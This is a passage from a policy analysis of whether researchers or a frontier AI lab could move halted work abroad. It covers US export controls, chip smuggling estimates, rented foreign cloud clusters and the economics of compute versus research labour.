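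Kessler later told Congress that, unlike licences, such letters do not need formal sign-off from other departments. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A laboratory that tried to send its weights abroad during a slowdown could expect a similar letter.

The letter had an immediate effect, but its legal basis is open to challenge. The law firm Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also long held that using software over a network is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has sued, arguing among other things that the department exceeded its authority.

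Using the power to restrict chip sales would be less novel, since chips are already on the control list. But the grounds for is-informed letters mostly concern weapons and military intelligence, and would be hard to apply to a civilian laboratory in Norway. Enforcing the worldwide requirement would be legally safer, but it would burden every Norwegian buyer of advanced chips unless BIS made exceptions.

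All these measures work best on future sales. If the new company or its landlord already had the chips, the United States could refuse replacements and upgrades, but it would need the host government's help to switch off the existing chips.

### The threatened tax on data centres abroad

President Trump has proposed a different way to keep computing in the United States. At a White House press conference on 20 November, he said his administration would put a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres in other countries. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. Trump did not give a rate or starting date, or explain which companies would pay.

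Trump's one example was a project in Finland. He did not name the company, but Google had announced a €13 billion investment there in September (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). The White House repeated his remarks in a summary that day without setting out a policy. By early December no order, bill or draft regulation had followed.

A tax would probably need Congress's approval. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and that Trump did not say whether he would ask for its approval. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), so he would soon need their votes.

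The threat also conflicts with the administration's policy in the Gulf. In July the administration gave eight American companies licence-free access to chips in the UAE, partly so that they could build data centres there. A tax on foreign data centres would fall on the same companies.

It isn't clear that the tax would reduce leakage. It would discourage American companies from building abroad, which would leave fewer chips there for relocated researchers. But foreign companies could build some of the same sites instead, with chips from the same suppliers. Washington has less influence over foreign owners, so the tax could result in fewer clusters abroad but less US control over them.

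### Whether a frontier company could leave

A whole laboratory moving abroad would set back the slowdown far more than two hundred researchers leaving, because it could take its model weights, code and money. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether, perhaps because of strict safety regulation. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it kept renting computing power from American cloud providers, the government could still act through them. Redwood Research argues that the president could block such a move under existing law and probably would.

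Moving chips out of the country is an export even if the company keeps them, and the president can decide which items need a licence. At the moment, though, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is not enforcing the licence requirement for most friendly countries, so a company could in principle ship its own servers from Texas to Norway without a licence. Moving a whole fleet would take months, which would give BIS plenty of time to react. A laboratory that rents servers from Amazon or Microsoft would also have to persuade the provider to move them.

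Chips already abroad are harder to control. Redwood Research assumes that most of the laboratories' computing is in the United States, but did not find good estimates of its location for every company. About 28 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States. Export rules apply when a chip moves or changes hands, so a company that already owned a cluster in Norway could keep running it. The government's main response would be to cut off new chips. This would work slowly at first, but at the recent pace of growth, a company with no new supply would fall behind within a year or two.

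The president could also restrict the company's access to money. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, then freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. This would not require approval from Congress. Redwood Research expects courts to accept frontier AI outside US control as such a threat, and notes that the government has used the act to restrict American investment in chips abroad. Foreign banks that do business in the United States, including nearly all the large ones, would also have to avoid dealing with the company, so it could have trouble even paying salaries.

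This looks like the strongest part of the case, because it does not depend on where the chips are. It would also work against the two hundred researchers if the president blocked American dealings with their new company. But the act exempts informational materials and ordinary travel, so lawyers could argue over whether model weights count as information. Courts have also ruled against Trump's tariffs. Redwood Research thinks the ruling matters little here, since tariffs are taxes and blocking a transaction is not, but the same distinction counts against the data-centre tax.

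Redwood Research considers it impossible for a company to avoid these obstacles by leaving secretly. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know, and the company would have to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often deal in batches of a few thousand. Some smuggling cases are much bigger, but even the largest alleged one is small compared with a frontier laboratory's fleet. Weights are much easier to hide than chips, but the company could not easily use stolen weights openly. If it released a very capable model without any sign of a large training run, investigators would ask where the model came from.

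The last step in the argument is that the company would lose its lead if it left without these assets. It would lose most of its compute, its American investors and its code, and what its staff remembered would probably not be enough to compete with the laboratories that stayed. This step is weaker in a general slowdown. If every American laboratory has stopped, a company that loses a year by moving may still be ahead of all of them when the slowdown ends. Its active competitors would mostly be Chinese laboratories, which started from behind. Losing its chips would still hurt the company, but the legal penalties would probably deter it more than the loss of its lead.

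### Political will, allies and gradual moves

Most of these powers belong to the president, who would have to choose to use them. Redwood Research expects Congress, security officials and the public to support using them. It compares a frontier company leaving to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The June letter to Anthropic supports this expectation, since it shows that the Commerce Department acted against a leading company within days of a model's release.

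In other recent decisions, however, the administration has dropped the diffusion rule, opened the UAE to chip exports and relaxed controls on some chips for China. By July 2026 BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures quoted by S&P Global. Redwood Research sees no contradiction between these decisions and stopping a laboratory from leaving, because chip sales abroad make money for American companies and a laboratory's departure would not. That seems right for a departing company, but it gives less reason to expect the US to stop a foreign start-up from buying Nvidia chips.

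A president who had halted frontier work because it was dangerous would have an obvious motive to stop it from restarting in Norway. But if Congress had imposed the halt by law over the president's objections, the president might leave the export rules unchanged. Congress could prevent this by writing the licence requirement into that law.

The US would find it awkward to confront an ally that hosted the company. Redwood Research think it would still act, perhaps by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting the company off from American services instead of punishing the host. They cite as precedents US pressure on allies to enforce chip controls against China, and sanctions that made European companies comply with US policy on Iran. But such pressure sometimes fails. Rhodium Group report that the Biden administration pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies servicing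 chipmaking machines already installed in China, and both refused. A country that had just gained a frontier AI laboratory might have even more reason to refuse.

A company could also shift its capacity abroad gradually. Redwood Research expect this to cause a substantial backlash, and cite the diffusion rule's 50 percent requirement as evidence of political will. But the administration withdrew that requirement, and companies are already shifting capacity abroad for ordinary commercial reasons. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that in September Anthropic leased a data-centre campus in Queensland, Australia, with a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts. The campus is due to open in stages from 2027 and to serve Claude's users in the region. OpenAI has signed a letter of intent for a 500-megawatt site in Argentina. Washington has so far responded mainly by threatening a tax.

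Both companies would still be subject to American law at these sites. If Congress's ban covered US companies wherever they operate, Anthropic could not legally train a forbidden model in Queensland. But the ban in the example applies only on US soil, so Anthropic could legally continue its work in Australia if the site's chips and networks were good enough for training. The wording of the ban could therefore matter more than any export rule.

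Individual researchers are the hardest to stop. Redwood Research concedes that its measures probably would not prevent people from leaving with their own money. Export regulations restrict some of what Americans may do in other countries. After the 2022 controls took effect, American toolmakers had to withdraw their service engineers from advanced chip factories in China, and even foreign toolmakers had to withdraw engineers with US passports. A similar rule could forbid Americans from helping to train frontier models abroad. The existing power covers mainly weapons and military intelligence, so Congress would probably have to extend it. Researchers of other nationalities would still be free to go.

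### How many chips get through despite the controls

If the United States did cut off a friendly host country, some chips would still reach it, as they have reached China despite a ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

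The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news investigations point to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases, of about 141,000 and 111,000 H100e, make up roughly 90 percent of that. Most of the allegations are unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. To allow for undetected cases, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, though it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

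A second estimate, made as a check and based on how many sellers were active in China and how much each one sold, gave a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the known cases. The two agree fairly well, given how uncertain both are. An earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk was 452,000.

Smuggling also grew, from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because tighter US controls in 2025 made it more profitable. Enforcement may now be catching up. Investigators have broken up several large operations, and BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

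Algorithm research would need 16,000 H100e at the high end, or about 3 percent of a year's smuggling into China at the 2025 rate. Repeating a 2025 frontier model would take 60,000 to 370,000 H100e running all year, or up to three-quarters of the smuggled total, and keeping pace with the frontier would take more than all of it. The chips smuggled into China also went to many buyers over twelve months, whereas the researchers would need most of theirs in one place at the same time. An embargo on a friendly country would therefore leave room for small-scale research, but a laboratory that depended on smuggled chips would find it very hard to match the leading ones.

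## Whether the work could run on rented foreign cloud capacity

The two hundred researchers could rent a cluster from a cloud operator in Malaysia or Norway instead of buying chips, and run it remotely. Chinese companies have done this on a large scale since 2025, because US law stopped them from buying the best Nvidia chips but let them rent. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted large rentals by companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but not rentals by Americans.

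### What renting a cluster involves

Most cloud customers rent a few servers by the hour, but a customer who wants to train a large model signs a contract for thousands of chips in one place, often for years, and has sole use of them. The operator provides the building, electricity, network and repairs. The customer copies its code, training data and any starting weights to the site and controls the run remotely. Copying takes days at most, since 500 terabytes would take less than five days over an ordinary business connection of ten gigabits per second.

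The researchers and the chips can therefore be in different countries. A government with no spare chips could take in the researchers, who could then rent a cluster in a country that would not have given them work permits. They could not stay in California, though, because the law in the example forbids anyone on US soil to train a large model, wherever the chips are. If Congress had banned only the use of chips located in the US, they could stay in California and rent a cluster in Johor.

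### Three kinds of landlord

How easily Washington could end the rental depends on who owns the chips and who made them.

| Landlord | Example | What the US government could do | What the host government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler's foreign data centre | Google at Waltham Cross, England | order the company to drop the customer | regulate the site, but hardly make Google defy a US order |
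| Foreign operator with US chips | Aolani Cloud in Malaysia | cut off new chips or blacklist the operator | order the operator to accept or refuse the customer |
| Foreign operator with non-US chips | Huawei at Horinger, China | block the researchers' money where it can | control the site completely |

The American hyperscalers would be the worst choice for the researchers, because Congress can regulate what they do anywhere in the world. That rules out most of the world's AI compute.

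A foreign operator with Nvidia chips doesn't have to obey an American order, but it will want more chips later. Its government may also prefer to cooperate. In November, BIS blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related companies, which it suspected of diverting chips. Malaysia promptly advised its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister had already said operators should comply with the new American chip rules.

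Operators with Chinese chips are the hardest for Washington to influence, but they have very little capacity for rent outside China. Huawei has shelved its foreign sales, and *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. For now, the researchers would realistically have to rent from a foreign operator with American chips.

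### How Chinese companies train abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance train language models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report. They moved more of this work abroad after April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20 chip. They sign long leases with non-Chinese operators, which keep legal control of the chips. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models for users. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, still trains at home because it stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans.

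Export controls are only part of the explanation. Techzine adds that Chinese demand for training capacity is growing faster than the country's own infrastructure.

Accounts differ on how much of the training has moved abroad. TechSpot reports that portions of the large runs take place abroad, while Tan thinks Alibaba and ByteDance have relied primarily on rented chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. Neither gives a figure in FLOP. Even TechSpot's more cautious account is good evidence that rented clusters can handle training near the frontier, since both companies' models rank high on international benchmarks.

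The largest reported rental is ByteDance's, from Aolani Cloud. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a plan for 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in 500 racks of 72, worth about $2.5 billion. Aolani was founded only in late 2023 and had about $100 million of hardware when the plan was reported. It had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Nvidia said it had no objection. According to The Decoder, ByteDance intended to use the new chips partly for AI research and development outside China.

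At 2.5 H100e per B200, the cluster would amount to about 90,000 H100e. Under the worked example's assumptions, it could complete 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A run the size of Claude Opus 4's would take about eight weeks, and one the size of Grok 4's about six months. One the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take just over a year, which is longer than the nine months Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

The other reported deals with a known number of chips are smaller.

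| Tenant | Where | Chips | H100e | Largest 90-day run (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (planned) | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | 2.4 |
| Tencent | a Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 | 38,000 | 1.0 |
| ByteDance (under consideration) | Indonesia | 7,000 | 18,000 | 0.5 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | 2,300 | 6,000 | 0.2 |

Together they come to about 150,000 H100e, less than half of what a 90-day run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need. The true total is probably much higher, because many rentals never become public. For example, Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the seven blacklisted companies, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

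### Why renting was legal

Using a chip through the cloud doesn't move it across a border. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a B200 chip could therefore use one remotely in Malaysia or Texas.

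BIS could still have restricted the foreign rentals, Tan explains, by attaching conditions to the chip exports, such as barring the buyer from renting the chips to certain customers. Neither the Biden administration nor the second Trump administration had used this power by May 2026, when Tan's analysis came out. Tan suspects the restraint was strategic, because open access kept customers using American technology and let Washington hold back the restrictions as a threat. BIS has fewer tools for data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American company in Texas is not an export.

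### What changed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule, took effect on 19 November. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will review applications case by case.

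"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the arithmetic. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 300 B200s. That many chips could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a five-hundredth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Aolani's planned cluster is more than 100 times over the threshold.

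The rule also covers some obvious workarounds. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and an operator that starts with permitted customers needs a licence when it switches to Chinese ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on TikTok, so ByteDance could keep some rented chips for that purpose, but someone would have to check that it wasn't also training language models on them.

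A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Before 19 November, the two hundred researchers could have set up a company in Malaysia and bought the best chips without a licence. They would now need one, unless the company's headquarters or ultimate parent was in the United States.

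Norway, Britain and Australia are not on the list, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Adding a country is now probably Washington's quickest way to cut off a friendly host, since the rule also abolished the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had not enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also removed the export classification for model weights. A company taking its weights abroad would face no general licence requirement for them, though the Commerce Department could still send it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

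### The Remote Access Security Act and customer checks

The November rule still controls chips, not cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to remote access, including access to chips inside the United States. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as awaiting action in the Senate's banking committee. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

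The act might not cover the two hundred researchers as individuals. According to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the act defines remote access as access by a "foreign person" through a network. An American citizen in Oslo is not a foreign person, but a Norwegian company that employed the researchers and signed the rental contract probably would be.

Any such restriction depends on providers knowing who their customers are. BIS now expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by Chinese companies. If a foreign data centre can't or won't disclose its ownership, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily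 report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Tan writes that a customer can defeat these checks by using a shell company to hide its owner, a virtual private network to hide its location, or several data centres to hide the size of its run. These methods would work better for a small research group than for a frontier project, because few customers rent 100,000 chips and a cloud provider's bank will usually want to know who is paying for them.

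### How far the Chinese example applies to Americans

ByteDance's rentals show that an operator in one country can provide a large training cluster for a customer in another. American researchers would be in a different and in some ways better position.

They would start with fewer legal restrictions on the rental itself. The November rule depends on where the customer's headquarters or parent is, so Aolani could rent its installed chips to a Norwegian or American company without asking BIS. An established laboratory such as OpenAI could even send new chips to its own sites in Malaysia without a licence, subject to monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). But the laboratory would need an American parent to get that exemption, and Congress could forbid that parent to train large models anywhere. If the laboratory moved its headquarters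 abroad, it would be less exposed to that law but would lose the exemption.

The Americans would also be defying their own government. ByteDance's engineers in Beijing can use chips located in Malaysia, and the US government has little power over them personally. American researchers would still have money and property within that government's reach, and Congress could extend the ban to citizens abroad.

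A departing company would have to give up most of its present suppliers. American laboratories depend heavily on hyperscalers, while Chinese companies have found other providers to rent from. Tan thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer foreign data centres to American ones because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. A laboratory that trains on Google's or Amazon's own chips might also have to rewrite much of its code to run on the Nvidia chips that most foreign operators offer.

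The two hundred researchers would also have much less computing power than ByteDance, which can add a Malaysian cluster to the chips it has in China, while they would have only what they rented. Aolani's whole planned cluster would be enough to reproduce a smaller 2025 model, but they would need about eight clusters that size to reach the low end of the range for keeping pace with the frontier.

The US government would probably learn of a rental that size, though perhaps not what the tenant was using it for. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, although they have the technical ability to do so. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. That power would be less useful against American citizens, or against anyone renting from a foreign operator.

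### How much capacity is free

About 5.8 million H100e are outside the United States and China, and hyperscalers own at least a fifth of them. That leaves up to 4.6 million with other owners, but most of these chips already have users. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned computing in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Few contracts that long will expire soon, because little of today's compute existed five years ago. If the world's compute has grown 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use then amount to less than 1 percent of today's total, and most are obsolete.

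Long contracts also make renting much more expensive for someone who needs a cluster for only one run. Tencent's December 2025 deal cost $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s, or about $32,000 per H100e over the contract. At that price, the 370,000 H100e for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $12 billion, compared with $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion for 90 days at hourly rates. But an operator has little reason to accept a 90-day contract when other customers will sign for five years. The researchers could sublet the chips after their run if they found customers and the operator agreed.

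The November rule could make it easier to find a cluster for the halted work. If BIS refuses licences for Chinese tenants, the companies renting to them will have large clusters already built for training and will need other customers. Aolani's cluster could be one of these if its chips have arrived. Nusajaya could matter far more, because much of the campus could become available in 2027 if its unidentified users are Chinese companies. BIS may instead grant the licences, in which case little would change.

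Future supply looks worse. Two days after BIS announced the rule, The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026) reported that bankers had stopped work on a loan to Aolani for more Nvidia chips. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want proof of a US licence before they release money for chips. Faisal reports that four loans totalling $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, and that Singapore bankers expect chip financing in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months.

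*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project who said that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess. The manager also said that operators had booked large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients, so some of the lost capacity may never have had chips on order.

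Lenders could also discourage data centre operators from renting to the researchers. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, an operator in Malaysia. According to Faisal, the clause makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default. Renting to two hundred Americans would not break today's rules. But an operator who expected Washington to change them during a five-year lease might ask for a large payment in advance, or refuse.

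An American slowdown would free some chips. If a law stopped OpenAI's large training runs, the company could use many of its research chips to serve users, and would need less capacity abroad for that. OpenAI would be unlikely to sublet its foreign clusters to former employees trying to get around the law, but lower demand from the biggest buyers should reduce prices and leave other operators with more to rent.

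The researchers could probably rent the 16,000 H100e or fewer that algorithm research needs. They might find enough to repeat a 2025 frontier model within months, especially if Chinese tenants have to leave. Renting the 700,000 H100e or more needed to keep pace looks out of reach in the near future, unless they could get all of Nusajaya and several other clusters.

### Whether to close the rental route

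Supporters of cloud controls argue that it makes little sense to forbid selling a chip but allow renting it. The same argument applies to a slowdown. If Congress bans a training run in Texas, but the same people can legally carry it out on rented American chips in Norway, the ban mostly adds cost and delay. Closing the route would also give Washington more bargaining power over host governments. Tan notes that the legal authority could be useful as a threat even if BIS never wrote a rule under it.

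The main cost is lost business. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that foreign clouds would bring the United States tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs. Host countries could also lose a lot. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. The early reaction there suggests that a rule can deter lenders from financing data centres well before officials refuse a licence.

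Tan also warns that customer checks could push foreign operators towards Chinese chips, which come without American conditions. This would be a serious problem for a slowdown, because an operator that no longer needed Nvidia could rent to anyone. The risk is smaller while China has few chips to export, but a slowdown of several years would give Huawei time to increase production.

China could retaliate against controls on its own companies, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after Washington widened its export controls. It would have less reason to retaliate over a rule aimed at American researchers in Norway, but Norway might object. Tan expects other governments to resent further American authority over infrastructure on their soil, and in this case the customers would not be breaking any local law.

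A rule against relocated frontier work could be much narrower than the November rule. Tan suggests that BIS could examine only clusters large enough for frontier-scale training. A threshold of 50,000 H100e per customer would be about 65 times the present one and would exempt nearly all cloud customers. It would catch a 90-day repeat of Claude Opus 4's training run, which would need 56,000 H100e, but a customer could do the same run in 180 days with 28,000 H100e. BIS could catch that too by counting each customer's total chip-hours over a year across all cloud providers.

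## Whether chips or researchers would hold the work back

The two hundred researchers could probably rent enough chips abroad for algorithm research, but not enough to keep pace with the frontier. How much this shortage would hold them back depends on how far their skill can make up for it. Anyone who judges leakage by counting foreign chips assumes that the location of compute matters more than the location of talent, a claim that can mean three things.

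- **Compute is necessary.** Nobody can train a frontier model without a great many chips, however good the team. Few people dispute this, but it doesn't set compute apart, since a data centre without researchers produces no models either.
- **Compute is scarcer.** A relocated group would run short of chips before it ran short of people. This depends on how much of each the group could get, and on how well one can replace the other.
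- **Compute is easier to withhold.** A government can refuse to license chip exports, while a democracy can seldom stop its citizens from emigrating. This could be true even if researchers were scarcer, because a government can only use the controls it has.

Most of the disagreement is about scarcity.

### How far people can replace chips

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs, research compute (K) and research labour (L):

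research effort = [w × K^r + (1 − w) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will use σ percent more compute per researcher. If σ is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

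Suppose every researcher at the halted laboratory moves abroad, but the host country has only a tenth of the compute they used before. Both inputs are set to 1 for the old laboratory and given equal weight. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 0.5, r is −1, and research effort falls to 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), or 18 percent of its old level. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5, and effort falls to (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 1)², or 43 percent.

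| Elasticity | All the researchers, a tenth of the compute | Ten times the researchers, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 37% |
| 1 | 32% | 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 302% |

Losing nine-tenths of the chips cuts research effort by more than half in every row. The rows differ more in how much recruiting would help. At an elasticity of 2, ten times as many researchers would more than make up for the missing chips, but at 0.5, even an unlimited number would leave effort at 20 percent of its original level.

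A low elasticity doesn't by itself show that chips matter more than people. If the two are weighted equally, a team with all the chips and a tenth of the researchers would also fall to 18 percent.

The two hundred researchers might be short of both chips and people. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e for research and development at the end of 2025. If a laboratory of that size employed 2,000 researchers, two hundred of them using the 90,000 H100e planned for Aolani's cluster in Malaysia would have about a tenth of its people and chips. Their research effort would be about a tenth of the laboratory's, however easily chips and researchers can substitute for each other.

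The formula covers only the search for better methods. The final training run needs its own compute, which extra researchers can reduce only by finding more efficient methods.

### What the estimates show

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, the companies used much more of it per employee. From the strength of that response, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes.

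They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the current frontier, their progress depends on how many such experiments they can afford. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of each full-size experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs experiments and researchers in fixed proportions.

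A team with all its researchers and a tenth of its compute would keep 46 percent of its research effort under one of these estimates and 10 percent under the other.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the 0.89 as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes.

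Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories randomly vary how much staff and compute teams receive and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In the meantime, some people use figures from other parts of the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument based on an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, though there is no particular reason to expect the same value in AI research.

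Laboratories' budgets also suggest how much each input matters, because a company that wants the most research for its money will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two-thirds and uses an elasticity of 1. On those assumptions, a team with a tenth of the compute would keep 22 percent of its research effort, while a team with a tenth of the researchers would keep 46 percent.

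This somewhat supports the view that chips matter more than people, if laboratories have their budgets about right. The elasticity is also likely to be lower over a few months than over several years, because a team needs time to redesign its research around fewer chips. A shortage of chips would therefore hurt research most in a short slowdown.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some discoveries may be of little use to a team with a small cluster. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested accounted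 for less than a tenfold gain.

They then compared old and new designs at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to a large 2023 training budget gave a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on how much compute is used: the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data.

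Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small budgets. Small teams may also fail to recognise a good idea, because a method that makes a big difference at scale can look unimpressive in a test that uses little compute.

The "large" budget in the calculation was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which five H100s could perform in 90 days. Almost any relocated team could therefore get the full benefit of the two big changes, and its members already know about both. The finding would hold the two hundred researchers back only if future discoveries follow the same pattern at much larger sizes. That is plausible but untested. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 30,000 times larger.

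Most past progress may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If so, the departing researchers would lose a lot by leaving their laboratory's data behind, and they would need chips to generate replacement data.

### Chinese laboratories, the Gulf and xAI

Chinese laboratories are the closest thing to a real test of what good researchers can do with few chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China's own chip production won't close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of capacity, according to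 Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

Even so, Chinese models are only months behind. Most estimates of the lag cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best of those are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open model took to match a closed model's earlier score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for particular skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

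| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
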